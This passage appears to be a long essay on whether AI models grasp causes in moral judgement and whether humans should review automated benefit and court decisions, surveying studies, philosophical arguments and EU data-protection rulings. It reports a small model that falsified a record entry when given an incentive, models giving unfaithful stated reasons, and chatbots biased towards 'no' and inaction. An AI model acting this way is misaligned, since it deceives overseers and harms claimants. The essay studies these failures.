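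GPT-4 matched people best, agreeing with them on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones when it had to choose between "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". These are poor scores. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on the moral stories, because people were split on 29 of the 62. GPT-4 did do better than chance on the moral stories where most people agreed, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.5 for guessing. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study, so these scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The study's design is still useful because it can help show whether a model and a person agree for the same reason.

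### Agreeing for different reasons

Suppose researchers give people and a model ten stories and ask whether an official caused a claimant's loss in each. People answer yes whenever the official broke a rule, while the model outputs yes whenever the official acted rather than failed to act.

| Number of stories | Broke a rule? | Acted? | People's answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
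| 4 | No | No | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The model and people agree on eight of the ten stories. But if an office used the model to review cases in which officials should have phoned a claimant and didn't, people would reject its answer every time.

To find such differences, Nie and colleagues compared the average answer to stories that have a feature with the average answer to stories that don't:

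$$\Delta = \overline{P(\text{yes})}_{\text{with feature}} - \overline{P(\text{yes})}_{\text{without feature}}$$

For rule-breaking, $\Delta$ is 1 for the people in the example and 0.6 for the model. For acting, it is 0.6 for the people and 1 for the model. So $\Delta$ shows that the people and the model differ, but it also makes the model appear to respond to rule-breaking, which doesn't affect its judgements. This happens because most of the officials who broke a rule had also acted. Nie and colleagues took their stories from published papers and didn't combine the features at random, so some of their estimates may have the same fault.

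Even so, models sometimes weighed these features very differently from people. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call something the cause if it was abnormal. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave abnormality more weight than people did, and the smallest models gave it none. People also tended to blame events that broke a rule more than events that were merely unusual, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the reverse. Models could often identify a feature without weighing it as people do. After seeing a few examples, text-davinci-002 labelled the causal features correctly 85.5% of the time and the moral ones 70.9% of the time.

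### Doing nothing and saying no

Later studies have tested whether verdicts are influenced by things that have little to do with the story. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The first of its four experiments used 13 moral dilemmas, 9 problems about cooperation and 285 American participants, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

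404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were. They had a separate bias towards answering "no". In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

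Both biases seem to come from the training companies use to turn a language model into a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues found them in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without that training, nor in one that researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. So these biases aren't evidence that learning from text leaves a model without causal concepts.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias towards inaction with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a deer is badly injured and your friend could kill it to end its suffering. The first question is whether you would have your friend kill it. The second is whether you would stop him if he were about to.

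| Answer about asking the friend | Answer about stopping the friend | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A preference for ending the deer's life |
| No | Yes | A preference for sparing it |
| No | No | A bias towards inaction |
| Yes | Yes | A bias towards action |

Among eight small or older models, the share of double "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of the three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. But Lee and colleagues had chosen scenarios likely to reveal the bias. The average rate was about 30% on those scenarios and about 17% on a random sample of all the scenarios they had prepared. Telling models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, but sometimes replaced it with a bias towards action.

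A double "no" isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone may think it wrong to have an animal killed, but also think that they shouldn't interfere if a friend decides to do it. That position depends on the causal distinction between bringing something about and letting it happen. Inaction always corresponds to "no" in this test, so a model that answered "no" to everything would get the worst possible score even if it had no attitude to inaction.

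Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers to moral questions. They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models were untenable.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate a model's judgement from these effects. Suppose an office asks a model, "Do you approve of stopping this benefit?" and, separately, "Do you oppose stopping it?" Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports stopping the benefit when "yes" expresses support, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Then

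$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

where $z$ measures how far the model leans towards stopping the benefit and $b$ measures the pull of the answer word. If $p_+$ is 0.3 and $p_-$ is 0.9, then $z$ is 0.2 and $b$ is $-0.6$. The model leans slightly towards stopping the benefit, but it will usually say "no" to either question. An office that asked only one of them would mistake this habit for a judgement about the claimant.

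Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials that also varied the order and labels of the options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was strongly biased towards answering "no", with a $b$ of $-0.91$, close to the largest possible value. About three quarters of this bias came from the word "no" and the rest from its position in the list. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias on yes-or-no questions. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever way round the question was put. Some of the newest models were among the more biased, although Claude Opus 5 had only small biases of every type when it reasoned at maximum length.

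More encouragingly, the models' underlying leanings were fairly stable. Huang also had them rate each option on scales with varied wording and, separately, state a decision in free text, which another model classified. The two methods largely agreed, with a median correlation of 0.87. The main comparison covers only 18 dilemmas, mostly about grave matters such as sacrificing one person to save others, so the result may not hold for benefit cases. But an office could at least ask for a verdict in free text, or ask each question both ways round.

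### What does agreement with people prove?

Agreement with a panel of people is a noisy measure of a model's judgement. If the public is evenly divided about a story, a panel of 25 randomly chosen people still has about a 23% chance of producing a clear "yes" or "no" under Nie and colleagues' rule. A model that correctly called the story ambiguous would then lose a point.

A model's agreement with people also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *MoCa*, adding the sentence "James is a consequentialist" raised one GPT-3.5 model's agreement on the moral stories by 8.1 percentage points, though the sentence added no information about the events in them. When the researchers assigned models different personalities, agreement differed by 18.6 points between the best and the worst.

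People can also agree on a mistake. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars. A test that scored models by how well they matched people's verdicts would reward this bias. Nie and colleagues avoid the word "accuracy" for a similar reason. People in their study were more accepting of harm when it saved the person who caused it, and the researchers suggest we may not want models to share that tendency.

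In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing tests give too much weight to whether a model reaches the expected verdict. They object that there may be no single right answer to compare a verdict with, because reasonable people hold different moral views. This is a good objection to using majority opinion as the answer key for a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. It has less force when an institution has already adopted a standard. If a school wants software to apply its meal policy as its staff would, the test should measure agreement with staff.

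Even perfect agreement with people's judgements would be weak evidence against premise 2, that current AI models lack causal concepts. The stories and people's typical answers come from published papers, which may be in a model's training data, so a model could learn that people blame Billy without considering what would have happened if he had stayed off the horse. Poor agreement would not strongly support the premise either, because a model may understand exactly what caused a death and still disagree with most people about whether causing it was permissible.

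### Performance, competence and stated reasons

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities make a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, a model has moral performance if it produces morally appropriate answers, and moral competence if it bases those answers on morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, says that people who credit models with moral expertise are assuming an ability that nobody has tests for yet. He doesn't think current systems have moral competence, but allows that future ones might.

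The researchers argue that competence matters even to someone who cares only about results, because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep giving good answers when many people use it. To test for it, they recommend unfamiliar questions, so that a model can't recall the answer, and variations on each question, only some of which should matter morally. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week should make no difference.

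Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discerning What Matters* that the scenarios in existing tests usually make the morally important facts obvious, and that few test whether a model notices missing information. A real file may contain forty pages about a claimant's work history and one line about a letter that never reached her. A model that judges a tidy summary well might miss that line, or might not realise it should ask whether the letter arrived.

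A model's stated reasons are limited evidence of its competence. When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain 20 of its answers that differed from people's, they found no case where it had misstated the story, while a much smaller model did so in 11 of 20. This suggests that GPT-4 wasn't just misreading. But *RFEval* found that models' stated reasons are often unfaithful, so the explanations don't show what produced GPT-4's answers.

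In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied where a model's reasons come from. They took everyday rules of thumb about fairness and cheating and used GPT-5 mini to write a norm-breaking version of each. They then trained separate copies of three small open models on the two versions and gave them dilemmas, such as whether an assistant that discovers a user's secret should tell the user's partner. The original models tended to justify their choices by appealing to safety and transparency. After training on the norm-breaking versions, they gave self-interested reasons, such as avoiding bad consequences. Prompt instructions could suppress or bring out these reasons, even in models without the extra training.

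The result isn't very surprising, because the two sets of training texts differed mainly in how self-interested they were. A model trained on the more self-interested set would give self-interested reasons even if it only copied the style. But this makes the reasons useful for tracing what a model learned from. Nguyen and colleagues accept that a model may make up its reasons after choosing, and argue that holding someone to account has always meant judging the explanation they offer, since nobody can observe their thoughts. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what a developer did to a model, but not for a claimant who wants to know why she lost her benefit, because a fact other than the one the model gave may have decided her case.

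A model can also act against its own judgements. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes pairs of scenarios that differ only in whether the model judges what someone else should do or has to act as that person. In one pair, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that a person should make an honest entry in a record. When it acted as that person, with an incentive to break the rule, it entered a different figure in 20 of 32 runs. This is one scenario and one small model, so it can't show how common the problem is. But an office that plans to let an agent stop benefits should test what the agent does as well as what it says about other people's conduct.

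### Changing a causal fact

A more direct test for causal concepts in moral judgement is to change one causal fact in a story and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Two of the features in *MoCa* are causal facts of this kind. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude judged harmful actions much more permissible when the harm would have happened anyway. People often do the same, and this seems to require some grasp of what would have happened otherwise. But no model clearly distinguished harm as a means from harm as a side effect, a distinction that matters to most people. Some of the stories differ by only a few words, but these estimates average over the whole collection, so other differences between the stories may have influenced them.

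*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that change one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as whether the weather is sunny or rainy, while leaving intentions and outcomes alone. A good judge's verdict should stay the same. This check is useful, but a model that condemned everyone would pass it perfectly, so tests also need to change morally relevant details.

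*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) takes philosophers' puzzles about causation, drawn as diagrams of events that trigger or block one another, and turns them into written questions. Some use abstract wording that models are unlikely to have seen in training. In one case, A poisons some coffee, and B would have done so if A had failed. The paper reports that models' answers often fit counterfactual thinking, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on a small test about interventions. However, the questions are about what caused an outcome, not whether anyone did wrong.

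A test that combined these ideas might use a story in which an official forgets to pass on a jobseeker's application for a course. The jobseeker was entitled to any free place, and the course would have got her a job, but she is still out of work. The tester then adds one detail and asks two questions.

| Added detail | Did his mistake harm her? | Was he careless? |
|---|---|---|
| A place was free | Yes | Yes |
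| The course was full, with no exceptions | No | Yes |
| The course was full, but the office always makes room for late applicants | Yes | Yes |
| A place was free, and it was raining | Yes | Yes |

The second row should change the verdict about harm but not the one about carelessness, because forgetting the application was equally careless whether or not it made a difference. The third row tests whether a model has only learned to associate the word "full" with "no harm". The fourth tests whether its verdicts change for no good reason. Suppose 90% of a model's answers for the first row are that the mistake harmed her, compared with 20% for the second, 85% for the third and 89% for the fourth. If the model also classes the official as careless throughout, and gives equivalent answers when the tester reverses the questions, these results are hard to explain unless it has inferred what would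 have happened without the mistake.

A mild bias towards "no" wouldn't invalidate the comparison, because it would affect every row. A very strong bias could invalidate it, because a model that always answers "no" shows no sensitivity to differences between the stories, even if it represents the causal facts correctly. Testers should therefore collect free-text answers too. They would also need many unpublished stories with the same structure and different subjects.

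A model that passed such a test would have a causal concept, on the modest reading of that phrase, and would be using it in a moral judgement. Someone who holds the more demanding view could look inside the model for a representation of whether a place was free, alter it, and see whether the verdict about harm changes while the verdict about carelessness stays the same. Passing both tests would show only that a model can use causal facts when the story supplies them. In a real case, somebody would still have to find out whether a place was free and whether the course would have got her a job.

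## Would a system that understood causes be fit to judge people?

Suppose the employment office buys a system with a complete causal understanding of its work. The system can tell what the course would do for each jobseeker and whether refusing her would harm her, and its forecasts stay accurate when a factory closes. If the lack of causal concepts were the only reason to keep a human in the decision, the office could now let the system decide alone. Several philosophers and legal scholars think the office still shouldn't, at least when the stakes are high, and most of their reasons have little to do with causes.

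### A judge that only predicts

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, imagines two judges. One is a Martian who knows the position of every particle and all the laws of physics, so it can predict the exact ink marks a human judge would have put on the page. The other is the syntax monster, which has found every statistical pattern in existing texts and can predict the same ruling word for word from the parties' documents. By assumption, neither ever makes a mistake.

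Each rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. An honest answer from the Martian would describe particles, and one from the monster would describe patterns of letters. Neither answer even attempts to justify the ruling, so Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle and keep his money. The argument runs:

1. A court should decide a case on a basis that at least aims to justify the outcome, such as a rule or a precedent.
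2. AI systems reach their outputs through correlations, and perhaps through causal inferences.
3. Citing a correlation or a cause doesn't even begin to justify a ruling.
4. So AI systems shouldn't decide cases, even if they always reach the same result as a good judge.

The Martian has a perfect causal model of the universe and still fails, so on this argument causal understanding wouldn't make a machine any fitter to judge.

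The standard in step 1 is low. A human judge who says only that a rule requires Tom to pay would meet it, even if the rule is bad. The standard also applies only where people care about the reasons behind an output. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist also relies on causes and correlations. The argument doesn't rule out breathalysers either, because a breathalyser only measures breath alcohol, while the law sets the limit and requires drivers to obey it.

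If the employment office has publicly adopted the rule that places go to the people the course would help most, the system's estimate supplies a fact, as a breathalyser reading does, and the reason for the decision comes from the rule. The argument has more force against a model that predicts the verdict itself. In the school canteen example, the model trained on normative labels does this, whereas the one trained on factual labels predicts facts, which a line of code turns into a verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues found the first kind more accurate, but with the second the school could more easily tell a pupil why her lunch was banned. Ebrahimi Afrouzi discusses their experiment and treats both kinds of model as predictors of human verdicts, which seems to overlook this difference.

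Step 2 is the weakest. Ebrahimi Afrouzi claims that a data-driven AI's decisions are really predictions of what people would regard as correct, and that no future system of this kind could do anything else. But training a system to make predictions doesn't determine how it makes them. The Othello network learned to predict moves by using a representation of the board. A legal model might likewise predict rulings by representing a rule and working out whether the case falls under it. One could test this by changing the rule and checking whether the rulings change as they should. If they do, it would be misleading to describe the system only as finding correlations, just as it would be to describe a judge only as firing neurons.

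Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that the comparison with neurons confuses two levels. On this view, brain activity corresponds to the electricity in a computer's circuits, and a judge's reasoning to the statistical processes those circuits carry out. This reply assumes that a machine has no higher level at which it applies rules, which is the point in dispute.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi is more worried by juries, which deliver verdicts without giving reasons and whose members may disagree about why they voted as they did. One possible answer is that juries settle only questions of fact, and another is that each juror has a reason but keeps it private. Ebrahimi Afrouzi isn't sure either answer works.

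### Do good reasons have to be the real reasons?

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would let an AI judge decide cases once it could write persuasive legal arguments, whether or not those arguments explain how it reached its rulings. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, defend a similar position on automated decisions in general.

They rely on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it for him. Getting the test is his motivating reason, but it doesn't justify donating, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

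Babic and colleagues think that nobody can reliably extract anything like a motivating reason from a very complex model. Tools meant to do so typically fit a simpler model to a single prediction after the fact. People can still give normative reasons for or against the model's decision. Suppose a patient wants to know why software put him 57th in a queue of 100 for a kidney. The top fifty places all went to White patients in their fifties in poor health, and the rest to Black patients in their twenties in good health. It is hard to see what could justify this queue, even with a good explanation of the software. Conversely, doctors have reason to trust paracetamol because it performs well, although nobody fully understands how it works.

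Babic and colleagues also compare their view to the way American appeal courts work. An appeal judge usually reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, and doesn't ask whether a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor secretly favours the police. But they allow that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, and this exception weakens the comparison. If a judge tossed a coin and then wrote an excellent opinion for the winning side, most people would want a new trial. So, at least in court, it seems to matter how the judge reached the decision.

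Their view is more convincing for a policy than for a single ruling. A hospital can say in advance what it wants from a ranking system, how it tested the system, and why it considers the resulting queue fair. These are then the hospital's actual reasons for using the system rather than excuses invented later. Such a justification works less well when nobody can say in advance what a good outcome would be. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks many legal cases are like this, and that in such cases an outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it.

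Justifying a policy can require causal knowledge. Suppose a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The policy may be defensible if the White patients are sicker, but it probably isn't if doctors are failing to recognise illness in Black patients.

Babic and colleagues think humans should provide the justifications for automated decisions, because data about what most people believe can't determine which values are right. But a human needn't justify every decision. For many decisions, they suggest, the people affected could apply for a justification, much as they might appeal.

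### Can an optimiser respect a limit?

Radha Sarma argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that norms can't govern today's language models. For norms to govern a system, Sarma argues, it must treat some limits as absolute rather than trade them off against benefits ("incommensurability"). It must also halt when it detects a threat to such a limit, even if continuing seems likely to produce the best result ("apophatic responsiveness"). For example, an autopilot that gets contradictory instrument readings will keep calculating, whereas a human pilot will recognise that nobody should fly on those readings.

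The argument then turns to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots:

1. People rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings as a single score, and developers train the first model to score highly.
2. A single score makes everything tradeable. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the model will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction.
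3. When people use the trained model, it always goes for the highest score. It can steer away from a penalised output, but it can't simply halt.
4. So the model can't meet either condition, however large it becomes.

None of these steps mentions causes, so the argument would apply equally to a model that understood them perfectly.

Step 3 is doubtful. In ordinary use, a language model uses fixed weights to calculate how probable each possible next word is, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The score isn't used in this process. Training favoured weights that led to high scores, but it doesn't follow that the model calculates the score or tries to raise it. Sarma makes the same distinction about people. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet humans are "adaptation-executors" who follow the dispositions that evolution gave them and don't constantly try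 to have as many children as possible. A trained network could be similar. Some networks may have learned to pursue their training objective, but this would need evidence.

Step 2 assumes that a system trained with a single number must treat everything as tradeable afterwards. A simple counterexample is a decision tree that an office trains on old files by minimising one number, the count of wrong answers. Let $h$ be 1 if the claimant has had a hearing and 0 if not, and let $s$ be the strength of the case for stopping her benefit. If officials never stopped a benefit without a hearing, the tree might learn this rule:

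$$f(h,s)=\begin{cases}\text{halt and call an official} & \text{if } h=0\\ \text{stop the benefit} & \text{if } h=1 \text{ and } s>0.8\\ \text{continue the benefit} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When $h$ is 0, the tree halts for every value of $s$. So no evidence is strong enough to make up for the missing hearing, even though the office trained the tree with a single score.

It is unclear whether language models learn such firm limits. Sarma points out that users can trick them into doing what their developers trained them to refuse, and that they often agree with a user's false claims. This is good evidence that their current limits are unreliable. A language model also normally gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so training alone can't guarantee that it will never break a limit. An office should therefore add separate checks. Sarma holds that an external check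 only manages an instrument and doesn't make it respect norms, though the paper leaves open whether a system that combines an optimiser with other components could do so. A claimant may not care whether the system itself respects norms, as long as the office never stops her benefit without a hearing.

The two conditions are also questionable as a test of who should decide. Sarma says that outside observation can reveal that a system lacks the required halting mechanism, but can never conclusively show that it has one. An office therefore couldn't use this test to confirm that its own caseworkers are fit to judge.

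### When the categories are wrong

In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, which is calculating with the representations a system is given, from judgement, which includes asking whether those representations fit the world. For example, if Smith's coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had bumped the desk, and he might have to revise the concepts he was using to make sense of the scene.

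Smith argues that a causal model isn't enough for judging people, because anyone who builds one has already divided the world into categories, and no set of categories captures everything that could matter. A model with "foot problems" as a variable could predict precisely how such problems affect someone's need for care and still misjudge the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems. The theorem about robust agents doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only what affects the agent's score.

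However, researchers can test the ability to spot a bad category. Smith was writing about systems that recognise faces and play games. A language model given an assessor's notes isn't confined to the boxes on the form, and might well flag that someone with no feet needs help. Researchers could plant similar errors in case files and compare how many models and caseworkers find.

Smith would probably say that passing such a test isn't enough, because he thinks judgement also requires caring about the truth and having something at stake. But if the aim is to get the amputee a caregiver, it's unclear why caring matters, except that people who care are more likely to notice the problem.

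Officials can't revise categories whenever they want. If every caseworker used a personal definition of disability, people with the same needs would get different decisions. So an office that wants this kind of judgement needs both perceptive caseworkers and a way for them to report a bad category to someone with the authority to change the form.

### Who answers for the decision?

In *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) distinguishes original decisions, such as setting the rules of a sport, from derivative decisions, such as applying them as a referee. Suppose a nurse follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain near the back of the queue, where she has a heart attack. If the guidelines were bad, the people who wrote them are responsible, not the nurse.

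Alrawashdeh argues that only a moral agent can be responsible, and that a computer can't be one unless it is conscious and can feel things like pain. Otherwise, it can't fully grasp why hurting people is wrong. On this view, if a computer made an original decision, there would be nobody to blame. A person harmed by the decision could no more accuse the computer of wronging her than accuse a heart attack of violating her rights. Alrawashdeh therefore concludes that people should make the original decisions.

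This still leaves many decisions that computers could make. Alrawashdeh classifies judges' decisions as derivative, because judges implement existing law, so her argument seems to allow the AI judges that Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects. But in practice, rules often leave much for others to decide. If a rule stops the benefits of people who don't make "reasonable efforts" to find work, someone has to decide which efforts are reasonable.

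In Texas A&M's *The ethics of AI*, the philosopher Martin Peterson says that the blame for harm from AI lies with its developers or users. But it can be hard to find a particular person who deserves it. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the case of Herbert, a manager who rejects a job applicant called April because software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Kozlovski considers three kinds of responsibility that Herbert might have:

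- Accountability: he doesn't seem blameworthy, because he had no way of knowing about the bias.
- Answerability: he can explain why he followed the software, but not why it recommended rejecting April.
- Attributability: the decision doesn't reflect his own values, so it would be unfair to call him a racist because of it.

A human made the final decision in this case, but he isn't responsible for the discrimination in any of these ways. Requiring a human signature therefore doesn't guarantee that someone is responsible for the decision.

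"Meaningful human control" is a philosophical framework for dealing with this problem. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, including the people and institutions around the software, to respond to the moral reasons relevant to the situation. The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and to appreciate their moral responsibility for its behaviour.

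Better causal understanding could help with tracking. If a claimant missed an appointment because the office sent the letter to the wrong address, the system should recognise this and treat her differently. But it wouldn't provide the responsible person whom the tracing condition requires. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, people disagreed about whether to blame the test driver, the engineers, the company or the legislators who had allowed the car on the road. Picking somebody to take the blame wouldn't satisfy the condition, because the responsible person must have suitable training and a realistic chance to act.

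At Herbert's company, this could be a director who orders tests for bias, understands the results and has the power to withdraw the software. The director wouldn't have to approve each rejection. So the argument from responsibility gives companies a good reason to put a competent person in charge of the system, but a weaker reason to involve one in every decision.

### Being judged by someone who understands the stakes

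Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks that something may be missing even when an AI makes the right decision and somebody is accountable for it. Doctors, judges and fellow citizens have duties towards the particular people whose lives they affect, including a duty of "recognition respect", which means taking seriously the other person's standing as a human being. When the stakes are very high, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, respect requires whoever makes and communicates the decision to appreciate what it means for that person's life. Susienka calls this "bearing the moral weight". She adds that people who leave such decisions to AI also degrade their own dignity, because they stop taking responsibility for themselves and their society.

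A causal model might correctly predict that a woman will lose her home if her benefit stops. Susienka also wants the decision-maker to share the vulnerability of the person affected. Someone who could lose a home shares that vulnerability, but software presumably can't. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

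A patient could object that her doctor respects her most by using the most accurate method available, then sitting down with her to explain the result. On this view, the doctor can show respect without working out the answer herself. This seems right if the doctor has thought about the recommendation and could reject it, but not if she has no power to change it and can only pass it on.

The argument also sets a demanding standard for human decision-makers. An official who approves hundreds of refusals a day without reading the files isn't bearing the moral weight of those decisions. To give people the respect that Susienka describes, an office has to give its officials enough time to understand each case. That may be practical for decisions about prison or eviction, but hardly for appointment reminders.

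### Choices where neither option is better

Some decisions are hard even when everyone knows exactly what would happen. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers should settle the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Kozlovski explains that Chang thinks a person can create a new reason to choose one of the options by committing to it.

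Chang proposes bringing humans into the loop at these hard choices. A system that scores every option will hide them, because one score is always higher unless the two are exactly equal. Kozlovski considers it absurd to calculate the best response to a mutiny over unpaid wages by giving each consideration a precise weight. He also describes a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to patient A instead of patient B. She can't justify this by citing A's age alone if other considerations favour B.

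Software could still detect some hard choices by checking whether its answer depends on disputed weights. In the earlier case where the course's effects were 10 and 15 percentage points, the worse-off group should get the places only if its jobs count for more than one and a half times as much as the other group's. If reasonable people accept weights between one and three, the software could report that it has no answer and hand the decision to a person. This is only a rough substitute for Chang's idea, because it still assumes that both considerations fit on a single scale. Some theorists would have software make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski warns that the software may not be much use if these cases are common.

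A bigger difficulty is deciding which human should make the commitment. It makes sense for people to commit to their own careers, because the choice helps determine who they become. It's less clear why a doctor's personal commitment should determine who gets a kidney. If one doctor favours younger patients and another favours sicker ones, a patient's chances will depend on who is on duty. The hospital could hold a lottery instead, or a public body could choose one policy for everyone. People would still settle the hard choices, but a committee might do it once a year.

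### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

Someone who cares most about the people affected might reply that accuracy matters more than any of this. Suppose officials review 1,000 benefits and wrongly stop 100 of them, while a system would wrongly stop only 40. Keeping the officials gives all 1,000 people a human decision but causes 60 more wrongful stops. If we can add these losses together, the officials are worth keeping only if going without a human decision is at least

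$$\frac{60}{1000} = 6\%$$

as bad as wrongly losing one's benefit. Many people might accept that price for something as serious as prison, but not for a parking permit. Those who believe in a right to a human decision may refuse to add up the losses at all. But they then owe the sixty people an explanation of why this right was worth their benefits.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that preventing automation without good reason can do great moral harm, but blames the delays and inconsistencies of courts on underfunding, which governments could choose to end. Until they do, claimants still have to put up with existing courts and offices.

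One compromise is to let the system decide first and give people a human decision if they ask for one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that everyone who lost would appeal, because the AI's decision lacked a proper basis. In a lawsuit like the one between Tom and Chris, somebody always loses, so humans might have to decide nearly every case again. The compromise suits benefits offices better than courts, because if a system approves 70% of claims, those claimants have no reason to appeal, and officials would have to review at most 30%.

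### Which arguments depend on causes?

None of these arguments depends on premise 2, the claim that current AI models lack causal concepts. Causal knowledge can help a system respond to the right reasons and help people check whether a policy is justified. But a critic could accept that machines understand causes perfectly and still argue that humans should be involved.

Some of the arguments might not hold for more capable machines. Smith and Sarma claim that AI systems lack certain abilities, but a future system might be shown to notice bad categories or to stop reliably at a limit. The syntax monster argument might also fail if a system could be shown to apply rules. The arguments from responsibility and respect would still hold for a more capable machine, unless people came to regard it as a moral agent who could share their vulnerability.

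The arguments also require humans to do different jobs. Responsibility requires someone who understands the system and can withdraw it, justifying a policy requires someone who can defend it in public, and hard choices require someone with the authority to set priorities. None of these people has to read every file. Only the argument from respect requires a human to decide the individual case, along with the syntax monster argument if its account of AI is correct. A reviewer who just signs what the software recommends wouldn't satisfy either argument.

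## Does human review correct the decisions that matter?

Premise 3 is that humans have causal concepts and will use them when they review a model's output. The first half is hard to deny, since most caseworkers know that a course can look successful only because keen people sign up for it. The second half is a prediction about what caseworkers do when given a file and a recommendation, and it could be wrong even if they all understand causation. Legislators have nevertheless made human review one of their main protections against bad automated decisions.

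### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

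Much depends on the word "solely". An office could employ somebody just to click "approve" and claim that a human decides. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), deals with a similar problem. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told her the score but treated the details of its calculation as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case worried that nobody would then have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender didn't have the information.

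The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the main doubt was whether a score is a "decision". The CJEU held that it is, if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Austria's highest administrative court relied on this ruling when it held that the jobseeker scores might fall under Article 22 even though advisers had the formal power to decide.

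*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the same court, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a cheap contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It may be acceptable to tell them how much different data would have changed the result, but as in the earlier loan example, they may still not know what to do.

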